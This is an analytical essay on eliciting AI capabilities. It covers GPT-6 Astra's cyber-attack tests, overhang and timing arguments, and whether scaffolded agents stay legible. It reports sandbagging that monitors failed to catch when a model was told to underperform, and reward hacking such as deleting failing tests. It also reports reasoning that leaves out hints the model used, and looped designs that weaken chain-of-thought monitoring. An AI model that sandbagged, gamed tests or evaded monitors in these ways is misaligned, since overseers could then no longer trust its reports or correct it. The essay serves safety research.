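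Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security. A user of ChatGPT or Codex might be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task that another company's software had started through OpenAI's programming interface would stop. The finding therefore made the product less useful for some tasks even after its release.

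Part of the delay had causes other than Astra's test results. After other agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It kept a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on hold until 28 August. Astra took no part in the break-in, and that pause was a response to weak containment. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first announcement about it, but the length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI's statements don't include an original release date.

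#### Whether elicitation produced the finding

The August announcement does not name any elicitation method, but the system card describes the tests behind the final decision. In the most important tests, experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and common research tools. Astra ran in the standard Codex scaffold with the reasoning setting at "Ultra", web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts supervised it for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research.

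Astra first broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user account and took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

Astra needed a scaffold to do this, and the tests gave it far more time and parallel work than most users would. But OpenAI used its normal coding scaffold for these tests and does not describe any specially designed prompts or extra fine-tuning.

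Elicitation revealed Astra's hacking ability, but the available evidence suggests that most of that ability came from the change of model. In an internal test of attacks on 22 pieces of software, Astra succeeded on 10 and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol 34.

A safety decision can also depend heavily on the choice of test. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully protected targets, whereas OpenAI's experts saw attacks on both a browser and an operating system. The two groups used different targets, and possibly different amounts of computation, so their results do not contradict each other. But Irregular's test alone would have given OpenAI weaker grounds for the Critical designation.

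The expert tests may still have understated what a skilled attacker could do by guiding Astra. OpenAI notes that security researchers usually guide an agent towards promising parts of a system and away from dead ends. Its own experts could not do this because they were testing whether Astra could work alone.

### What happens when a test elicits too little

Under-elicitation can unintentionally bring a release forward. If a test fails to elicit a dangerous ability, the developer may release the model without safeguards that its own policy would have required. Someone with a better scaffold may then find the ability when many people already have access to the model.

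Stronger elicitation can raise a model's score enough to cross a safety threshold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a forecast by Pimpale and colleagues that gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33% on SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. If a safety policy required action at 50%, only the second score would trigger it.

Starace tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason through several steps. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst. That gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organizes the model's steps.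 GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 4 to 6 points. An evaluator who has only one scaffold cannot know in advance whether the choice of scaffold strongly affects the model being tested.

A test can also miss an ability because its time limit is too short. Astra first succeeded in OpenAI's browser test after 29 hours, so OpenAI would have recorded a failure if it had stopped the test at 24.

Refusals had a similar effect in one of OpenAI's biology tests, which has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI treats a score of 80%, its expert baseline, as a warning sign. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many questions or answered them only partly. OpenAI counted all of those as successes, which raised the score to 90%.

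This correction is deliberately generous, because Astra might have answered some of the refused questions wrongly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested the model, leaves out refused questions instead. Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial answers, so by SecureBio's method it would have scored 38 out of 44, or 86%. Both methods put it above the warning level. For its most serious biology tests, OpenAI also used a version of Astra without the usual training to refuse. The two versions scored similarly on three new tests where OpenAI reports both, and neither crossed the threshold.

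Generous scoring can also lead developers to restrict a model that is less capable than it looks, if they treat every refusal as a hidden success or give credit for memorised answers. Astra scored 100% on one test of attacks on known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of them had appeared in its training data. In one run, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used another that it had memorised. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

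All of these corrections assume that the model is trying. A model that deliberately underperformed in a safety test would also score too low, and more time or a better scaffold might not correct that. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the company's monitors often failed to notice. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed without being asked, though this result does not show that Astra does so.

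## Whether drawing out ability now slows progress later

Improving AI agents today could slow progress later by using up easy gains that people would otherwise find all at once when more money arrives. Paul Christiano made this argument in July 2023 and guessed that the harms and benefits were about equal. Nobody has measured how much early work slows later progress. The argument was strongest when developers had put little effort into agents. They now put in a great deal, at least for programming, so it applies mainly to kinds of work they have neglected.

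### Why early gains might slow later progress

Christiano then ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they were spending only millions on the agents built from those models, and good agents mattered a lot for overall performance, a small further investment would bring a large improvement. Christiano called these neglected gains "dry tinder" because companies would take them quickly once agents looked profitable.

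If ten easy improvements to agents were available at the start of 2023 and engineers found two a year, four would be left at the start of 2026. If nobody looked until 2026, all ten would be left, and a well-funded industry might find them within months. The underlying models would also be stronger by then, so governments and safety researchers would face a larger jump in capability with less time to respond.

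Christiano thinks the same applies, more weakly, to other kinds of AI investment. If AI companies buy every available chip this year, they can train bigger models next year. To grow again, they need manufacturers to make more chips and then to build new factories, which takes much longer. He suggests the world would have been safer if someone had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using many more of that era's slower computers. Further progress would have required enormous spending, which governments could have regulated more easily. He is less sure that faster progress would help now.

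### His guesses as a formula

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that an extra day will be worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful as it is now, because researchers could then study dangerous failures in systems close to the ones they worry about, and because governments seem to respond mainly to what AI can already do.

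If *c* is the number of days returned and *v* is the value of a later day compared with a day now, then

net value = *c* × *v* − 1.

The net effect of speeding up agents is *cv* − 1, where *c* is the number of days regained later for each day lost now, *v* is the value of a later day relative to a day now, and the 1 is the day lost now. With Christiano's central guesses, the result is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the speed-up neither helps nor harms. If no time comes back, *c* is 0 and the result is −1, however valuable later days are. If *c* is 0.9 and *v* is still 2, the result is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = +0.8. The speed-up breaks even when *v* = 1/*c*.

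| Days returned (*c*) | Net value if *v* = 1 | Net value if *v* = 2 | Net value if *v* = 4 | Break-even *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | None |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 | 1.1 |

All of these inputs are guesses, and values that Christiano considers reasonable can make the result positive or negative. He thinks a later day may often be worth much more than two days now, which would favour early work. But he notes that *c* can be negative. It should average zero across everything that drives AI progress, because moving all of it forward by a day would bring powerful AI one day closer, with no later slowdown to offset the gain. *c* is above average for neglected areas, because they can expand easily later, and below average for heavily funded ones. He thinks it is above zero for most software work and well below zero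 for improvements to chips.

Christiano tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance, partly because he considered scaffolded agents safer than larger models. But he strongly discouraged people from working on agents as a way to improve safety, because AI companies were already looking for the same improvements and a safety researcher would add little.

### Objections to the argument

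Early work on agents also builds skill. One reader of Christiano's post replied that people who practise now will be better at building powerful agents when stronger models arrive, but accepted that engineers who start later would learn faster because they would have better models to learn with. If the added skill outweighs the lost easy gains, *c* is negative. With *c* at −0.2 and *v* at 2, the net value is −1.4, which is worse than if early work had no later effect.

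Successful agents also attract money to AI in general, including larger models. Christiano accepted this, and it was one reason he was unsure whether better agents were good overall. He rejected the stronger claim that faster progress now leads to even faster progress later. He thought the previous ten years of AI suggested the opposite, but he did not explain that analysis and said the issue was not completely straightforward.

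Another commenter thought the main question was whether someone would have done the work anyway. In 2023, someone released an agent called ChaosGPT with instructions to destroy humanity. If people were going to build such agents soon regardless, evaluators could learn something by trying a similar one first under controlled conditions. Building a much better version that nobody else would have tried is harder to defend.

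The formula doesn't capture this because it assumes a full day of acceleration. If another team would have found the same improvement a week later, publishing it brings it forward by at most a week, and any time returned later is correspondingly small. People independently discovered step-by-step prompting in 2020, which suggests that many easy gains are like this. For such gains, it matters little whether *c* is 0 or 0.9.

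The argument also assumes that people will get to use the time they gain later. One reader who otherwise found it persuasive pointed out that the next large jump in capability could be catastrophic, in which case people would never get that time.

History gives limited support for sudden catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers a related worry that if governments banned AI progress for five years while chips kept improving, developers could train much larger models as soon as the ban ended. The post looks for similar jumps in other technologies and concludes that there are none. A LessWrong comment on the post concedes that land speed records partly fit the pattern, but the jump did not last and few people worked on the problem. These cases count only weakly against Christiano's argument because they concern inputs that improve during a pause,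 while his argument is about neglected design work.

Agents offer another weak test, because people have since invested in them. One LessWrong commenter used an AI model to look for a change of pace in METR's time horizons and found one in 2024, around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when the doubling time fell from about eight months to five (*p* ≈ 0.03). A burst of easy gains in agent design could explain this, but so could better base models or more reinforcement learning, and the data are not enough to distinguish between them.

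### The claim that developers move on too soon

How much time early elicitation can give back later depends partly on how much unused ability models have. Gabriel Alfour, in a 2025 LessWrong essay on AI overhang, thinks they have a lot. He argues that when OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew about most of the abilities people have since found in it. Willison (2023) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, making a similar point about GPT-4. Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could do, and that everyone would find out over the coming years.

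Alfour's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A developer has to choose between studying its current model and building the next one. Competition pushes it towards the next one.
2. Each model therefore keeps abilities that nobody has found.
3. Safety policies set limits on what a model may be able to do, and act when tests show that it has reached them.
4. By the time a test shows this, the model's real ability may already be far past the limit.
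5. People tend to treat unknown abilities as if they did not exist, so they set the limits too high.

Alfour contrasts this with a world in which a developer starts on the next model only once it is confident it has got the most out of the current one, which would leave less undiscovered ability. He also warns that people might notice the overhang only after a pause, when engineers returned to existing models. Governments might then want to withdraw models that had seemed safe at release, but, as one reader replied, nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are already public.

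Alfour and Christiano would partly agree about what to do if the overhang were very large. Christiano wrote that if the right agent design could already make existing models transformative, the most important task would be to notice this and slow down work on models beyond GPT-4. People could then get useful work from relatively safe models. They disagree about open research on agents. Christiano thinks its effect on the pace of AI is roughly neutral or mildly good, while Alfour sees it as contributing to the race.

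### How much unused ability is left

The most detailed reply to Alfour's essay guessed that the overhang had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning, which should bring out most of what a model can do on tasks like those it trained on. The commenter thought a gap might remain on office work and other tasks without clear answers. But a tester could estimate an upper limit for that gap by assuming the model could do as well on those tasks as on the ones it trained on.

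For example, suppose an agent completes 80% of programming tasks that take a person an hour, but only 30% of office tasks of the same length. The tester would assume that better elicitation could raise the office figure to 80%. This is cautious if the office tasks are no easier for the model than the programming tasks. The method doesn't help with a task that has no good counterpart in training, and the same commenter thought that serious effort might make models much more useful for developing biological weapons.

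Other readers gave examples of the remaining gap. In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop, and the company blamed many of Claude's mistakes on a lack of careful prompts and suitable business tools. One commenter estimated that engineers had spent at least ten times as many hours on Claude Code's scaffold as on those for similar experiments. Another replied that models may be worse at using graphical programs than at writing code, so more errors on graphical tasks do not prove poorer elicitation.

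Alfour argued that even an hour spent learning about prompts still brings very large returns. When a reader asked what current models could do with better elicitation, he answered with general methods such as prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolds. He said that in three years people would know much more about how to use today's models, even if nobody could give an example now. That is plausible, but it would be equally plausible whether the overhang was large or small.

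Another commenter suggested a better test, which was to see whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier, given the best available elicitation, could match current ones. If they could, the overhang would amount to at least that many months.

#### What later results suggest

None of the 2026 studies described here runs that test in full, but several cover part of it. On familiar programming tasks, little ability seems to be left unused. Newer or more elaborate scaffolds gave strong models no significant gain in the Qwen Code experiment, in METR's tests of Claude Code and Codex, or in the Kaggle competitions that Brilliantov and colleagues used.

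Models seem to have more ability left to draw out on work that developers have trained them for less directly. For example, more complete scaffolds still helped strong models rebuild whole programs.

GPT-6 Astra's recent jump from 62.7% to 99.9% on unfamiliar games is weak evidence of a large overhang, because it came largely from a kind of memory that OpenAI's customers already had.

These experiments test only methods that people have thought of. METR left two published agent designs, Reflexion and Language Agent Tree Search, out of its 2024 comparison because both need feedback on several attempted answers, which its tasks do not allow. A new kind of method could also draw out much more ability. One commenter doubted that better scaffolds would add much more, but said the success of reasoning models had shown a large overhang in post-training, and did not know how much of it remained.

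#### Buying ability with more computation

Someone could also spend much more on each task, such as by running many attempts or letting a model reason for longer. The commenter who thought the overhang had shrunk guessed that this might move capabilities forward by 6 to 12 months, at a cost too high for most uses. GPT-5's highest reasoning setting was already fairly expensive, so the commenter saw limited room to go further. Another commenter replied that a sensible level of spending is not necessarily close to the useful maximum.

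Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting a model use longer reasoning well. In one of his examples, chains of thought became about 30 times as long. Training that brings out ability this way raises the cost of every later use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) accepts that harder tasks often require more steps, but points out that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls fast.

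Because costs fall over time, spending more now could provide an ability earlier. The formula that converts a compute-equivalent gain into years also works for prices. If the cost of a given level of performance falls tenfold a year, paying ten times as much today gives a lead of a year, and paying about three times as much gives six months. This works only if the current model can do the task when given more computation. A well-funded company or government could then have an ability months before most users could afford it, and safety testers with small budgets would tend to miss it.

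#### What this means for the timing argument

Christiano's estimate of half a day depended on agents being neglected. Developers now compete over scaffolds, copy one another's features within months and train their models to work as agents. By his reasoning, the days returned should fall as investment rises, and could become negative. Half a day therefore looks too high for programming agents in late 2026, but it may still be reasonable for neglected work, such as running a small business, where modest effort could bring large gains.

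### The evaluators' dilemma

Alfour also used the overhang to criticise METR and AI Village, a project that publicly shows AI agents working on open-ended tasks. In his view, such evaluators give people false confidence that a model is safe if they elicit its abilities poorly, and are doing public work on making AI more capable if they elicit them well.

The evaluators' small contribution weakens the second criticism. In METR's 2024 experiment, OpenAI's post-training improved GPT-4 far more than METR's scaffolding did. A small team is unlikely to speed up an industry that already employs many people to do the same work. But the comparison strengthens the first criticism, because a small team is more likely to miss an ability that a developer or a later user will find.

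Evaluators can also publish results without publishing their methods. When Christiano wrote his post, the team that became METR had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude. It reported how many agents completed each task but did not release transcripts or details of the agents. One commenter had feared that developers would compete for the best score on the test, and suggested reporting only the highest result for each task across all models. However, when the methods are secret, outsiders cannot check whether the evaluators did the elicitation well.

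Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the effectiveness of elicitation as a messy empirical question. For instance, fine-tuning on human demonstrations may understate a model's ability if the model would do better with strategies people do not use. One reader of Alfour's essay worried that such gaps could gradually widen as models advance, even if no model deliberately hides its ability, and that each shortfall would look like an ordinary failure.

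### Whether to publish what models can do

Evaluators who elicit an ability must then decide whether to tell anyone. Christiano argued for sharing tests, results and accounts of what agents do well or badly, even when this reveals small improvements in agent design. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI. He was not a neutral judge, because he had helped start the evaluations team and wrote at its request.

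Much of his case is that published tests mainly inform governments, other scientists and the public, since people who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do. Companies trying to advance AI as fast as possible are also short of chips and trained staff, so extra enthusiasm speeds them up only a little. A developer that underestimates its model may secure it poorly or wrongly assume that the model cannot recognise a test.

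Readers could accept this case without accepting Christiano's argument about agents. One commenter was much less sure that faster progress on agents was harmless but still supported sharing test results. Christiano agreed that either argument was enough to justify sharing them.

Publishing a test might speed up AI progress more than publishing a scaffold. In a LessWrong discussion about testing whether models can do science, one researcher was willing to measure the models but reluctant to keep improving a scaffold for them. A commenter replied that measuring them was probably riskier. The scaffold in Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, may have mattered less than the belief the system created that language models could carry out research from start to finish. Hard tests also give developers a target and show which approaches work. The commenter did not know whether such tests do more harm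 than good, partly because large developers may already have equally good ones.

#### A survey before a funding decision

In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, issued two calls for research proposals, one for tests of language model agents and one for studies and forecasts of the models' effects on the world. Cotra (2023), who announced the calls, expected such work to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits outweighed this.

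Cotra first wanted to avoid the "unilateralist's curse". If ten groups can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic group may take it even when the other nine think it is harmful. So she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI for several years. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (2023) reports the 30 replies.

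| Overall view of the funding call | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Of the 47 people Cotra asked, 25 were in favour, but not all of them were confident. When she asked for their first instinct, 16 people liked the idea and 11 felt torn. Even if all 17 who did not reply had been opposed, 53% would still have been in favour. This gave her good reason to think she was not acting against the judgement of the people she had asked.

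Cotra's survey is weak evidence about the actual effect on AI progress. She chose whom to ask and told them her own view before they answered. One respondent, Christiano, is married to her. She also asked respondents to ignore whether the money and time could do more good elsewhere.

The written answers suggest that support has limits. Nate Soares, who had no overall view, thought tests could give a false sense of security and saw no workable plan for responding when they found dangerous abilities. Oliver Habryka leaned in favor, depending on how much new agent development the call paid for. He opposed something like a $5 million training run on many game environments, but thought fine-tuning runs costing less than about $1 million were probably good on balance.

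Habryka's distinction proved hard to maintain. A later post, which The Nonlinear Library republished, objects that the grants would pay for developing agents. It quotes a group whose main project was OpenDevin, an open-source programming agent that later became OpenHands. It also quotes Max Nadeau, who told applicants that building a test often takes some work on an agent good enough to show what existing models can do, though he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

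## Whether these methods favour designs that people can inspect and rely on

A system is legible if people can see what it is doing, and reliable if it does a task correctly each time and stays within its rules. A system can have either property without the other. Elicitation at first made AI agents more legible because it relied on written steps and tool calls, but written reasoning has become a weaker guide to what the newest models are doing. Since 2024, agents have become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. The newest ones do break far fewer rules. There is little evidence that elicitation itself caused researchers to choose more legible or reliable designs.

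### The 2023 case for agents built from readable steps

In his 2023 post on the timing of AI progress, Christiano also argued that, at any given level of ability, an agent is safer if more of that ability comes from a scaffold and less from a large model.

AutoGPT, an early open-source agent, pursued a goal through steps that a person could read. At each step, the model chose an action that someone who understood the goal would probably approve of, so it would tend to avoid plans most people would find unacceptable. Nobody had to turn the goal into a score for the agent to maximise. This removed the usual cause of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

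A good scaffold can also let a weaker model do the same work. Christiano worried that models might behave well in training only because it serves some other aim, and he thought this less likely in simpler models. Splitting a task into parts that people understand also gives them more places to intervene. Suppose an agent recommends a supplier by listing candidates, comparing their prices and then writing its advice. A manager who doubts the advice can read the price comparison and rerun that step alone.

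*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) made a similar case for agents that keep their goals, beliefs and plans in text files. The main example is Smallville, a simulated town where a language model reads a character's goals and memories, writes a plan for the day and revises it as events unfold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design eases three problems.

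- Designers may reward the wrong thing. One system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and earned its reward for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the brick over. A goal written in words leaves less room for this.
- A system may learn a goal that merely accompanied the intended one in training. An agent that had collected shields to survive monsters went on collecting them in a world without monsters. A written goal can separate the end from the means.
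- People often cannot explain what a neural network does. They can explain an agent's actions from its recorded goals and beliefs, as they would explain a person's.

To estimate the benefit, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from four probabilities by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith: that safe advanced AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI (0.4), that some systems then seek power (0.65), that they permanently disempower humanity (0.4) and that this is a catastrophe (0.95). Their product is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should lower it about tenfold. Dividing the first and third probabilities by three and lowering the second to 0.585 would do this, for example, but all these figures are judgements.

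The argument depends on whether the text files control the agent. A language model still has to interpret the goals in them, and someone reading the files cannot see what else the model learned to pursue in training. The argument is therefore stronger for a model trained mainly to imitate human writing than for one trained largely with rewards. Some supporters of scaffolded agents accepted this in 2023. They wanted an agent's ability to plan and act to come from its scaffold, and would have used fine-tuning mainly to instil traits such as honesty.

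### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka replied that developers would not keep building agents this way. He expected them to train agents end to end, probably in complicated game-like environments, so that a single training process shapes everything the agent does from request to result. Such training does not reward readable steps for their own sake, so he expected agents to do more of their planning inside the network.

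Habryka thought this had already begun, because training on human ratings favoured short answers. He also doubted that current models worked in human-like steps, because AutoGPT did not work well and OpenAI's coding model Codex solved problems in one go, faster than he could type. He considered end-to-end training the fastest route to capable agents and one of the hardest to make safe.

Christiano responded that he expected models to benefit increasingly from written steps and tools, compared with answering at once. He agreed that on questions of any fixed difficulty, the written reasoning could become less faithful, because a better model might no longer need it. He gave a 50% chance that dividing work among model calls that each see only part of the context would help about as much as chain of thought. He also expected agents trained end to end to keep using steps that people could at least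 superficially follow, and thought such training would improve performance only marginally.

### Rewarding approved steps and rewarding results

Christiano still wanted to use some reinforcement learning, because he thought agents built without it would probably be uncompetitive. He proposed rewarding each action according to an overseer's judgement of it rather than its results.

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that fails two of its ten tests. It could correct the faulty calculation or delete the two tests. If the reward depends only on whether all remaining tests pass, both actions earn the full reward, and training makes both more likely. If the reward were instead given for each step, an overseer would read the proposal to delete the tests and give it a low score.

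The disadvantage of step rewards is that the overseer has to recognise a good step. When the program AlphaGo played move 37 in a famous game of the board game Go, live commentators thought it was a mistake, but it proved pivotal. An overseer scoring each move would probably have marked it down, whereas an outcome reward would have credited it with helping to win the game.

Christiano guessed that step rewards would make a safe approach about 30% less likely to be hopelessly uncompetitive than training agents only to imitate good examples. He accepted that developers might still need some outcome rewards.

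Scoring an agent's written reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that if training rewards reasoning for being, say, short or inoffensive, the text may become a poorer record of how the model reached its answer. Outcome rewards put no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good. A developer could score only an agent's actions, but some pressure may still carry over to its reasoning, because the same weights usually produce both.

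Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, think that using step rewards to encourage better reasoning might make some models safer. They also think a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of legibility for a large improvement in behaviour.

### How the predictions turned out

Christiano was right that written reasoning and tools would become central to AI agents. The evidence on dividing up work is mixed, since subagents helped strong models rebuild whole programs but gave no significant benefit in the Kaggle competitions. He guessed that end-to-end training would add little, but Epoch AI's estimate of the gains from reasoning training suggests it adds more.

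Habryka was right that developers would train agents on outcomes at a large scale. Reward hacking also followed, and METR had to report separate results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with and without successful cheating. But models' reasoning stayed readable for longer than his argument suggested. According to Korbak and colleagues, when models exploited flaws in their training, their reasoning often showed it in phrases as plain as "Let's hack".

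One reason, according to Korbak and colleagues, is that ordinary models need to write in order to reason at length. Models also learn from human writing, so they tend to use words with their normal meanings. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only out of habit. Monitoring is therefore more dependable for harmful acts that need long planning than for those that need little thought.

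Readable reasoning can still be incomplete. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, for example by reading its reasoning. The evidence on it became less reassuring during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control their written reasoning, which made that reasoning more trustworthy. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that monitors did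 better when they could read the reasoning as well as the actions.

In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The trend seems to have continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card reports that monitoring its reasoning was again less effective in some tests (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

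Astra became better at following rules even as it became harder to monitor. OpenAI found that it respected security boundaries better than Sol did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. These results come from the developer, and if the software that raises the flags reads the model's reasoning, a less monitorable model could receive fewer flags for the same behaviour. The evidence that Astra is harder to monitor came largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to avoid detection, so it shows what the model can do, which may differ from what it normally does.

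### Why reasoning is becoming harder to monitor

Written reasoning is less useful to an observer when a model can solve harder problems without it or has more control over what it writes. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured both abilities at OpenAI. Base models that were better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning, and some changes to the network's design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

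The same kinds of training teach the next model behaviour that previously came from scaffolds and prompts. For example, a developer that fine-tunes a model on successful traces is training it on text that a model wrote. The results from Pachocki and colleagues suggest that the legibility a scaffold provides may not last once the behaviour is in the weights, though they don't show that such traces in particular reduce monitorability. An engineer can also read a rule in a scaffold, because it is a line of code or text, but once training has replaced the rule, the engineer has to run tests to find out whether the model still follows it.

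#### Reasoning that never becomes text

Designs that save money can also be harder to inspect. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* that OpenAI built part of Astra as a looped transformer. An ordinary model has to write more text to do more thinking, but a looped one can pass a token through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. Some of the reasoning then exists only as numbers inside the network. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

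Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that the company cared about monitoring. He and other OpenAI researchers said it had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder even without such design changes. The study he later published with colleagues partly supports him. It found that better base models need less written reasoning, but also that some design changes contribute.

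Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide technical standard for monitorability.

#### Paying for legibility

Some evidence supports Christiano's claim that weaker models can be safer at equal ability. Inc. Russia reports an OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. A company with millions of users would pay for the extra computing power on every request, so it has a strong reason to choose the model that writes less.

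Developers could also train models to be more legible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra post-training stage that rewards reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's answer. The reward does not come from a monitor, so the training does not teach the model to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models without that problem.

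### What an average success rate leaves out

Legible reasoning does not make an agent consistent. If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, or 35%.

To have a 90% chance of ten successes in a row, the agent would need to succeed on about 99% of attempts.

The same 90% average can describe a much more dependable agent. Suppose a customer-service agent always handles nine types of request correctly and always fails on a tenth. It will succeed ten times in a row on any of the nine, and the company can send requests of the tenth type to a person. An agent that fails at random on 10% of requests of every type is harder to use, because the company doesn't know which requests to check.

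Some elicitation methods make agents more consistent. For example, a majority vote over three independent attempts would raise a 90% success rate to 97.2%, and the chance of ten correct results in a row from 35% to 75%, at about three times the cost. The vote has to take place before the agent acts, because the agent may not be able to reverse an action such as paying a refund.

### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

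In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested whether agents had become more reliable as they became more accurate. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent can change bookings or pay refunds. They left out the other 24 airline tasks in the original test because those contained errors.

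Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made the tools fail at random, then asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

| Part of reliability | What the researchers measured | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Little improvement |
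| Robustness | Whether performance survives rewording, new formats and failing tools | Most models already coped with formats and tool failures, and rewording still caused problems |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures | The match improved, but the ability to tell success from failure improved only on τ-bench |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are | Far fewer violations |

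The consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose two agents both average 60% on ten tasks. One solves the same six tasks every time and never solves the other four, so it scores 1 on every task. The other solves each task in three of five attempts, so it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 on every task. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. The score also depends more on accuracy when accuracy is high, since an agent that averages 95% must score at least 0.81.

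Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, and much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the rest of the time. The headline finding of small gains therefore excludes one of the areas that improved most. Violations still occurred, most often incorrect charges and refunds.

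The study provides little direct evidence about elicitation, because it used only one scaffold for each test. The closest comparison is between models with and without reasoning. The reasoning models were generally more reliable, but their accuracy had improved more than their reliability. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning makes models succeed more often on problems they could already sometimes solve, but the benefit seems to carry over only partly to work with tools and customers.

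### How scaffolds affected compliance in a simulated bank

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, did vary the scaffold. He gave four open models the job of customer-service agent in a simulated bank, with rules based on European law. For example, a customer could withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days, and the agent had to refuse after that. Each model worked in five scaffolds:

- In the pipeline, the bank's software ran the relevant checks first and the model returned a single decision.
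- In the tool loop, the model chose one action at a time and had the full manual in its prompt.
- The search version was the same loop, but the model had to search for the rules.
- The memory version added 80 harmless entries about the customer's history to the loop.
- The reviewer version used a second copy of the model to approve or block every message and every action that changed something.

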